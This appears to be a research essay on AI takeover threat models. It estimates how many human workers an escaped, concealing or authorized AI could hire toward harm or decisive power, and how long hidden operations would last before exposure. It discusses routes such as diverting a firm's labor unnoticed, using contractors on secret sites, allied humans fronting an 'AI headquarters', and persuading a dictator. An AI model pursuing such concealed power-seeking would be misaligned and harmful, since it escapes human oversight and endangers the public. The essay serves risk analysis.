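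| Benchmark | People | Duration | Worker-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 at peak | Under 3 years | 200,000 |
| Apollo and other human spaceflight | 270,000 at peak | 1961 to 1968 | 1.5 million |
| One advanced chip plant | 12,000 at peak | 3.5 years | 21,000 |
| One large data center | 5,000 at peak | 6 years | 15,000 |
| British Army, regular soldiers | 70,000 | Permanent | 70,000 a year |
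| American electric utilities | 400,000 | Permanent | 400,000 a year |
| World chip industry | Over 2 million | Permanent | Over 2 million a year |

All of these numbers leave out at least some suppliers. The army figure excludes the navy, the air force and the people who make the equipment, and the utility figure excludes gas field workers and most outside contractors.

### The argument that it takes a state

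Many skeptics think only a workforce on the scale of a state could give an AI decisive power. They argue that lasting power requires control of territory and industry, that an AI depends on people for its electricity and chips, and that its opponents will be strong, partly because they will have AI too.

The number of people needed to control territory depends on how hard the inhabitants resist. A US Army manual from 2006 suggests at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants when fighting an insurgency. At that ratio, a country of 10 million would need 200,000, and the world's 8.2 billion people would need 164 million. The ratio comes from wars in which part of the population fought back, and surveillance or armed drones might lower it a lot. Rulers can also govern with few people of their own if many others work for them. In British India, about 1,000 senior civil servants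 governed some 300 million people, relying on an army of more than 200,000 and a much larger number of local police, clerks and tax collectors. An AI could do the senior civil servants' work, but people would still have to do the other jobs.

The premise about electricity and chips is the strongest of the three, at least today. In 2025, the American research institute RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Its report lists the ability to keep running without human maintenance among the capabilities an AI would need.

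Losing the people who run the power grid would hurt an AI much sooner than losing the people who make chips. A data center usually has backup fuel for days at most, while chips last for years. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six and a half years.

The AI also wouldn't need to keep the whole system going. American data centers used between 4% and 5% of the country's electricity in 2023. A twentieth of the utilities' workforce is 20,000 people, although nobody can run a twentieth of a power grid separately. A site with its own gas-fired power plant might need only a few dozen people to operate the plant. Others would have to supply gas and spare parts, and all of them would need food, housing and doctors. Cotra's estimate that an AI might need between 1,000 and a million people still seems right. A workforce at the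 low end could keep a stockpile of chips running for a few years. Making new advanced chips probably requires the high end or more, since TSMC alone has 83,825 employees and is short of workers, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*.

Even so, this dependence protects people less than it seems to, because it gives an AI a reason not to kill the people who maintain it but no reason to leave them in charge. An AI could take power and keep them working, as a conqueror who needs miners can keep the mines open. In the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI relies on human workers until machines can replace them. The need for human labor therefore mostly affects when an AI could do without people.

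In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capability and power are different things. Organizations give a system control over important matters only after it has proved reliable on smaller ones, and defenders can use AI too. If they are right, the AI must beat the combined labor of everyone else. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that a balance of power between many AI systems wouldn't help if the systems cooperated against people. Neither argument shows whether they would cooperate. An AI that behaved well until it had enough power, as in Karnofsky's scenario, would weaken the safeguard of requiring proven reliability but not remove it.

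### The argument that a small workforce is enough

The opposing view is that an AI could gain decisive power with far less labor by using it well. The best-known source is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). As Cold Takes summarizes it, an AI with "cognitive superpowers" could plan better than any person and develop advanced weapons that were quick and cheap to build but could overpower human armies. If such weapons are possible, the Manhattan Project is a poor benchmark, because a better design would avoid most of the labor.

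Karnofsky thinks human-level ability would be enough for a takeover if there were enough copies of the AI. He assumes a system that takes 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that they would be useful outside fields that can absorb many knowledge workers. It still finds his conclusion about a takeover plausible.

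The history of the atomic bomb gives some evidence on how much labor design can save. The design laboratory at Los Alamos and the smaller sites grouped with it had at most a couple of thousand employees, less than 2% of the project's peak workforce. Most of the others built and ran factories, so removing every designer at Los Alamos would have barely changed the total labor. The Soviet project had spies' reports and the knowledge that a bomb was possible, yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that it used about 600,000 people, more than the American project.

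This comparison isn't decisive. The Soviet Union was poorer and had just come through a devastating war, so it may have needed more people for the same job. Many American engineers outside Los Alamos also worked on designing the factories, and a much better designer might have needed fewer factories. Still, the evidence favors the skeptics on projects that use known methods. A large saving would have to come from a method that people haven't thought of. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticized the idea that AI will improve itself explosively, gives reasons to doubt that such inventions would arrive quickly. He argues that good ideas get harder to find and that the slowest step in research holds back the others. If that step is a physical experiment, the AI would need laboratory workers to develop the labor-saving method.

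Destruction takes less labor than control. A few people can disable a factory that took thousands to build. But destroying things gives an AI decisive power only if its opponents can't recover and its own supplies survive. An AI that damaged the power grid badly enough to defeat everyone would probably also cut power to its own servers. It would need protected supplies of its own, which would require much of the labor that destruction was supposed to save.

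An AI could instead take over institutions that already have a workforce. Coups are the best historical support for the small-workforce view. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, argues that they succeed mainly when the plotters convince the rest of the armed forces that the outcome is already decided. A few thousand soldiers may be enough, and the existing officials then work for the new government. However, coup leaders usually have ranks and friends in the army, which an AI can't easily get by hiring couriers.

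In a slower version that Karnofsky describes, human allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, creating an "AI headquarters" that legally belonged to people. The AIs there would earn money, recruit more allies and build factories until the site, like some small countries today, was too dangerous to attack. The early stages need little labor, because renting a server takes none and even a $10 billion data center needs only about 500 permanent staff. Defending the site openly would take far more if it required a mid-sized army, which would add 70,000 worker-years every year. Karnofsky also suggests that a government might agree to protect the AIs, in which case the government would supply the soldiers.

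### Hired people as a bridge to robots

The most important argument for a small workforce is that an AI might need it only for a short time. Once robots can do all the physical work, including building more robots, the number of willing humans stops mattering. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a simple calculation of why robots could spread quickly. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after

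$30,000 / $30 = 1,000 hours,

which is about 42 days, or six weeks, if it works around the clock.

The calculation assumes that the robot is as fast and reliable as a person, that there is useful work for it all night, and that electricity, repairs and the AI that controls it cost nothing. It also assumes mass production. Binder thinks $30,000 is realistic at the volumes of the car industry, because a humanoid uses similar parts, and notes that a child-sized model already sells for around $13,500. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked at half a person's speed would pay for itself in about 280 days. The $30,000 robot would take about 14 months if it replaced someone who earned $3 an hour. Both would still be good investments, so the exact payback time matters less than whether a robot can do the job at all, and today's humanoids often can't.

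A quick payback also doesn't mean that robots can double their numbers in six weeks, because turning the savings into factories takes time. Binder estimates the speed of growth separately, using 2017 government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He finds that a fully automated economy that reinvested its output could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. He assumes no new technology except an AI that can do all remote work and operate machines, and he says current systems are not close to that.

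Starting from today's economy would be slower. In Binder's projection, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in two more, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. He also thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories during the boom. The transition to robots may therefore need more human workers at first than the economy has now, which would be hard to manage with a small hired crew.

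A hidden operation would have to start much smaller. If an AI somehow owned 1,000 good robots and doubled their number every year, it would need about five years to match the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. That would take about 29,000 robots, since each works about 8,760 hours a year, compared with 2,000 for a person. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the yearly doubling applies to an economy with all 402 industries. A thousand robots in a warehouse can't make their own chips or steel, so the AI would have to buy them from companies that people run.

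The last few human jobs could also prolong an AI's dependence on people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a good answer to economists who expect slow growth, but an AI that wants to do without people would still need one-twentieth of the workforce, which is 20,000 people in American electricity and over 100,000 in the world's chip industry.

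However, an AI might not have to build the bridge itself. If robots pay for themselves within a year, companies will build millions of them for ordinary commercial reasons, with their own employees and money. Karnofsky imagines people manufacturing robots without knowing that the AIs that helped design them had left a way to take control. In that case, the AI would have commissioned almost none of the labor. Binder argues similarly that a country with few people but automated industry could outproduce a much larger rival. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. At that point, power depends much more on who controls the robots than on the size of the hired workforce.

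### Serious harm and decisive power

Serious harm needs much less labor than any of the projects in the table. Nineteen hijackers carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the official American inquiry estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. The sabotage campaign in Europe involved 172 identified people over four years. Some harm takes no hired labor. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate, through computer networks alone. Skill and intent limit such groups more than the number of people does. The suitable benchmark is therefore a group of a few people to a few hundred, working perhaps 1 to 100 worker-years in total.

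The right labor benchmark for decisive power depends on how an AI would get it. The ranges below are judgments based on the projects and workforces described above.

| Outcome | Suitable benchmark | Rough labor |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Small groups behind past attacks | 1 to 100 worker-years |
| A base that others can't easily shut down | A data center and a mid-sized army | 15,000 worker-years to build, then about 70,000 a year |
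| Decisive power through new industry | Manhattan Project to Apollo, plus electricity and chips | 200,000 to 1.5 million worker-years, then hundreds of thousands to millions a year until robots take over |
| Decisive power through existing institutions | A coup, followed by ordinary government | A few thousand people at first, then the state's own workforce |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of at least 2,000, so an AI's ability to hire enough people to do serious harm is very weak evidence about whether it could rule. The fourth row is the hardest to judge. Its first number is small enough to be worrying, but the people involved would need to hold positions of authority, and the number of worker-years an AI could buy is a poor measure of whether it could win them over.

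## What do the limits come to when put together?

If each paid hour costs $25 and half the budget goes to wages, $1 million a year pays for 10 full-time workers, $100 million for 1,000, and $10 billion for 100,000. An escaped AI might earn about $1 million a year. A concealing AI could have $100 million if a large company put it in charge of a department, and only an authorized AI could plausibly have $10 billion.

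The table lists the values used in the calculation. Where an entry has three values, the first gives the least labor, the second is the central value, and the third gives the most labor. The budgets of the concealing and authorized AIs are fixed because an owner chooses them.

| Input | Escaped AI | Concealing AI | Authorized AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $100,000, $1 million, $100 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
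| Share left for wages (a) | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Cost of a paid hour (p) | $90, $25, $4 | $90, $25, $4 | $90, $25, $4 |
| Yield (y) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Direction factor (d) | 0.1, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.7, 1.2, 1.7 |
| Exposure rate (h) | 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 | 1/100, 1/1,000, 1/10,000 | None |
| Delay before anyone stops it (D) | 10 days, 3 months, 1 year | 1 day, 1 month, 1 year | None |

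Many of these numbers are guesses. The escaped AI's yield, for example, could easily be half or double the central estimate of 0.4. Its direction factor is 1.0 for simple errands and 0.1 for beginners doing long, unfamiliar work.

If a hidden operation plans to last T years, its expected output in ordinary worker-years is

Output = y × d × N × (1 − e^(−hNT)) × (1/(hN) + D)

The term with the exponent is the chance that someone exposes the operation within T years. The last bracket covers the labor done before exposure and during the delay that follows. An authorized AI has nothing to expose, so its output is y × d × N × T.

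The escaped AI with its 10 workers has about a 10% chance of exposure each year (10 × 1/100), and a 26% chance over three years. It can expect 27 paid worker-years out of a possible 30. At a yield of 0.4, those produce about 11 worker-years of finished work.

| Three-year operation, central values | Escaped AI | Concealing AI | Authorized AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers the money pays for | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
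| Workers it can reach | 25,000, scattered | Whoever agencies and contractors can supply | Whoever its owner can hire |
| Workers it can supervise | 5,000 on errands | Thousands with foremen, a few dozen on a secret site | Over 100,000 with foremen |
| Binding limit | Money | Money, or supervision on a secret site | Money |
| Paid worker-years | 27 | 1,030 | 300,000 |
| Output in ordinary worker-years | 11 | 740 | 290,000 |

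Money is by far the tightest limit on the escaped AI, but even 10 workers would put in 20,000 hours a year, which is about 385 one-hour errands a week. Mehta and Deshkumar counted that all of RentAHuman's clients together filled about 150 places a week in its first fortnight, so the AI would have to hire on other sites as well.

The concealing AI also runs out of money before people, and exposure then prevents about two-thirds of the 3,000 worker-years its budget would pay for. If it has to put everyone on one site and can't tell a foreman what they are building, supervision becomes the limit. With 30 workers, its output falls from 740 worker-years to about 60.

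Paying for foremen reduces the number of people the authorized AI can afford by only about 6%.

### Changing one input at a time

To find out which inputs matter most, analysts usually move one between a low and a high value while holding the rest constant, as the US Government Accountability Office describes in *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis*. The table does this for the escaped AI, once with $1 million a year and once with $100 million.

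| Input changed | Output with $1 million | Output with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 140 |
| Budget | 1.2 to 140 ($100,000 to $100 million) | 48 to 1,040 ($10 million to $1 billion) |
| Share left for wages, 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.3 to 17 | 60 to 220 |
| Cost of a paid hour, $90 to $4 | 3.2 to 39 | 68 to 670 |
| Yield, 0.2 to 0.8 | 5 to 21 | 70 to 280 |
| Direction factor, 0.1 to 1.2 | 1.1 to 13 | 14 to 170 |
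| Exposure rate, 1/10 to 1/1,000 | 4.8 to 12 | 100 to 480 |
| Delay, 10 days to 1 year | 10 to 11 | 51 to 440 |
| Yearly chance that someone finds its servers, 1/2 to 0 | 6.4 to 11 | 140 |

With $1 million, the budget, the hourly cost and the direction factor matter most, and the delay hardly matters because exposure is unlikely. With $100 million, varying the delay changes the output almost ninefold, because the AI gets most of its labor after exposure, while investigators work out who is doing the hiring. Because exposure also comes early, a hundred times as much money produces only thirteen times as much work.

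The table omits reach and supervision because, for scattered errands, those limits could be several times lower without changing the results. On a single site, however, they would cap the workforce at about 30, and an AI with $100 million would get about 26 worker-years instead of 140.

The exposure rate of 1/100 is much higher than the leak rates Grimes derived from real scandals. At his highest rate, one exposure per 4,100 worker-years, the AI with $100 million would get about 900 worker-years of output. At his lowest rate it would get about 1,200, the same as if nobody ever exposed it. Grimes used the lowest rate in his own calculations to favor the conspirators.

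This kind of test changes one input at a time, so it can't show the whole range of outcomes, a limitation that GAO's *The Limitations of Sensitivity Analysis* also points out. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) represents every combination of inputs as a point in a cube. Changing one input at a time reaches only points near the center, never the corners, and with ten inputs it leaves over 99.75% of the cube unexplored. The escaped AI's estimate has ten inputs, the eight in the table plus reach and supervision.

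With every input at its least favorable value, the escaped AI gets about seven hours of finished work in three years. With every input at its most favorable value, it employs about 11,000 people and gets roughly 12,000 worker-years of work. The second total is more than three million times the first, but either outcome would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction.

### How the errors combine

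When inputs multiply, so do their errors, and it is easier to add up their logarithms. Some errors cancel: if one input is three times too high and another three times too low, the product is right. For independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the product is uncertain by

3^√n

where n is the number of inputs. Four such inputs give a factor of 9, not 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. A central estimate of 100 would then mean anything from about 11 to 900. Six inputs give a factor of about 15.

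This is a version of the rule in *Combining uncertainty components*, a measurement guide from NIST, the US standards institute. When independent quantities are multiplied, the squares of their percentage errors add up, so three inputs that are each uncertain by 10% give a product uncertain by about 17%. NIST's formula is an approximation for small errors, but the same idea works for the larger errors here if we use logarithms.

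Applying the method to the movements in the escaped AI's $1 million column shows that the estimate could be about 50 times too high or 20 times too low, so the true figure is probably between 0.2 and 200 worker-years. The table gives the same calculation for the other two cases.

| Case | Central output | Rough range | Central output compared with the Manhattan Project's 200,000 worker-years |
|---|---|---|---|
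| Escaped AI | 11 | 0.2 to 200 | 1/19,000 |
| Concealing AI | 740 | 80 to 2,500 | 1/270 |
| Authorized AI | 290,000 | 30,000 to 2 million | 1.4 times |

The ranges are approximate because exposure makes the output rise more slowly than the budget. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method, developed for AI-assisted cyberattacks. It turns experts' most likely values and ranges for each input into probability distributions, then simulates the result with many random draws. This method would handle the exposure formula properly, but it wouldn't make the guesses about yield more accurate.

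The width of the range matters as much as the central figure. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows this with an invented example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star, and each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes the middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

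For hired labor, the high end of the range is the worrying one. If the range runs from a twentieth of the median to 20 times the median, and has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, the average outcome is about five times the median, because a few very large outcomes pull it up. An escaped AI would most likely buy very little labor, but the rare one that found a lot of money would account for most of the expected total.

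### Against the benchmarks

The escaped AI's 11 worker-years fall within the 1 to 100 that suffice for serious harm. But they consist of harmless errands, done by people who see nothing to report. Work that police would investigate has a far higher exposure rate and would end much sooner.

The escaped AI can't do anything larger. A base that others can't easily shut down takes about 15,000 worker-years to build, which is 1,400 times the central estimate of the labor this AI could get. With every input in its favor, it would get 12,000 worker-years, which is still too few, even if the base had no army to defend it. The concealing AI would get a twentieth of the 15,000, or a sixth at the top of its range.

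The authorized AI's 290,000 worker-years exceed the Manhattan Project's total but are only about a fifth of what Apollo and the rest of human spaceflight took. The comparison with the Manhattan Project assumes that half the budget goes to wages. If labor took a sixth, as it probably did at TSMC's first Arizona plant, the budget would buy about 96,000 worker-years, and matching the Manhattan Project would take about $21 billion a year.

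GAO's *Sensitivity Analysis in Cost Estimating* defines an input as "sensitive" if changing it by 10% to 50% would lead to a different decision. By that standard, whether an authorized AI could match the Manhattan Project is sensitive to its budget, the share left for wages, its yield and its direction factor, because a fall of about 30% in any of them would bring the total below 200,000. The escaped AI's failure to reach any of the larger benchmarks is not sensitive to any input in the table, because changing one input alone could not close the gap.

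Holding on to power is harder for the authorized AI than building something once. It gets the labor of about 96,000 full-time workers, while American electric utilities alone employ 400,000 people. The utilities already pay those people, though, so an AI with a government's backing wouldn't have to.

An AI could seek power with hardly any hired labor by persuading a ruler who may already command an army. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that a very persuasive AI could win over a dictator by offering technological or political advantages. The figures above don't measure how likely that is.

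### Hiring contractors instead of individuals

A contractor's tradesman billed at $90 an hour costs about $111 per ordinary hour of work, while an individual running errands at $25 an hour costs $62.50. An escaped AI with $1 million would therefore get about 7 worker-years from contractors, compared with 11 from individuals.

With $100 million, contractors produce about as much as strangers hired online, or more. The money pays for 278 contractors instead of 1,000 strangers, but each contractor is more productive. If contractors are as likely as strangers to expose the operation, the output is almost the same, 137 worker-years instead of 140. If they believe they are working for an ordinary client and the exposure rate is ten times lower, the output rises to about 490 worker-years.

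Contractors help most on a single site, because they bring their own foremen. On a secret site, a contractor would raise the concealing AI's output from about 60 worker-years to about 470 on the same budget. Even if the builders became suspicious and the exposure rate rose tenfold, the AI would still get about 100 worker-years.

This option mainly suits a concealing AI, since an escaped AI has no real company behind it to sign the contract.

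### Redirecting part of a large firm's labor

An AI concealing its activities might not need to hire anyone, because it could divert the labor of a firm's existing employees. For example, a warehouse team might spend its afternoons sorting parts that no customer ordered. In a firm with 100,000 employees, 1% of the labor is 1,000 worker-years annually, and the firm already supplies the equipment, foremen and wages.

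The best evidence on how long that could last comes from fraud inside companies. In the latest study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a typical case ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, according to Accounting Today. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A concealing AI with 1,000 workers and an exposure rate of 1/1,000 can also expect a year before exposure, so the central estimate of 740 worker-years fits this variant too.

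The 12-month figure covers only detected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) examines companies that had used the auditor Arthur Andersen, whose collapse brought its former clients extra scrutiny that uncovered existing frauds. The paper estimates that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If a diversion of labor also had a one-in-three chance of exposure, spread over three years, the expected output would rise to about 1,800 worker-years.

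That may overstate what the AI could do, because a thousand diverted workers would be hard to hide. At $50,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year. The average fraud in the examiners' study cost $1.46 million, enough to pay 29 workers for a year, and the median cost $104,000, enough for two.

The AI could also spread the diverted work across all 100,000 employees, at about 24 minutes a week each. Each person's share would be too small to wonder about, but 100,000 people would see part of the operation. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of exposing it, the operation would last about four days on average. Spreading the work would be better than using 1,000 people full-time only if the exposure rate per person fell more than a hundredfold, which is possible for tasks that small.

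If the AI diverted 5% of the firm's labor for three years without anyone noticing, it would get about 11,000 worker-years, less than the 15,000 needed to build a large data center. Organizations lose the same share of their revenue to all fraud combined. Diverting 5% of the labor at a firm with a million employees would yield more than 15,000 worker-years, but an AI that can divert 50,000 people unnoticed already has something close to control of the firm.

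### Where the multiplication misleads

The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but more money tends to bring more scrutiny. An escaped AI with $100 million a year has almost certainly stolen it, and large thefts bring investigators who can trace its servers. If they find the servers after three months on average, even if no worker talks, and stop the operation within ten days of any exposure, the output falls from 140 worker-years to about 40.

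Harder work lowers the direction factor, and usually the yield as well. If the same AI gave its workers skilled jobs they had never done, a direction factor of 0.5 would cut the 40 to 20, and a factor of 0.1 would cut it to 4, which is less than an AI with $1 million would get from simple errands. The cheapest workers are also often the hardest for an anonymous client to pay.

Checking work also takes labor. YeckehZaare found that 551 of 779 listings called for more than one kind of proof. A worker who photographs the job, films it and sends a screenshot has less time for the job itself, so an AI that checks carefully enough to catch bad work also gets less done with the same labor.

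Other links between the inputs make the range wider. A more capable AI would probably earn more, give better instructions and hide better, so those inputs would be high together or low together. Murray and colleagues point out that simple ways of combining probabilities often assume independence when it doesn't hold. In an aircraft cost example in GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements*, adding a 90% correlation between related parts of the estimate left its middle value almost unchanged, at $2.612 billion instead of $2.611 billion, but raised the 80th percentile by $24 million. When there are no data on correlation, a handbook for American defense and space programs recommends assuming a correlation of 0.3.

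GAO's advice about adding costs also applies to multiplying these inputs, because multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If all of the escaped AI's inputs have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, its range widens from 0.2–200 worker-years to about 0.03–500. The top of that range is only a thirtieth of the 15,000 worker-years needed for a base.

Taking the lowest of the three central estimates causes a different error, an overestimate, when two of them are close together. Suppose the AI has enough money for either 500 or 1,500 workers and can supervise either 500 or 1,500, with each outcome equally likely and the two limits independent. Both limits average 1,000, so the central estimate is 1,000 workers. But the AI can employ 1,500 only if both limits turn out high, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it employs 500, so the average is 750. This hardly affects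 scattered errands, where money is by far the lowest limit. It matters on a single building site, where an unknown client could reach a few dozen workers and supervise about as many.
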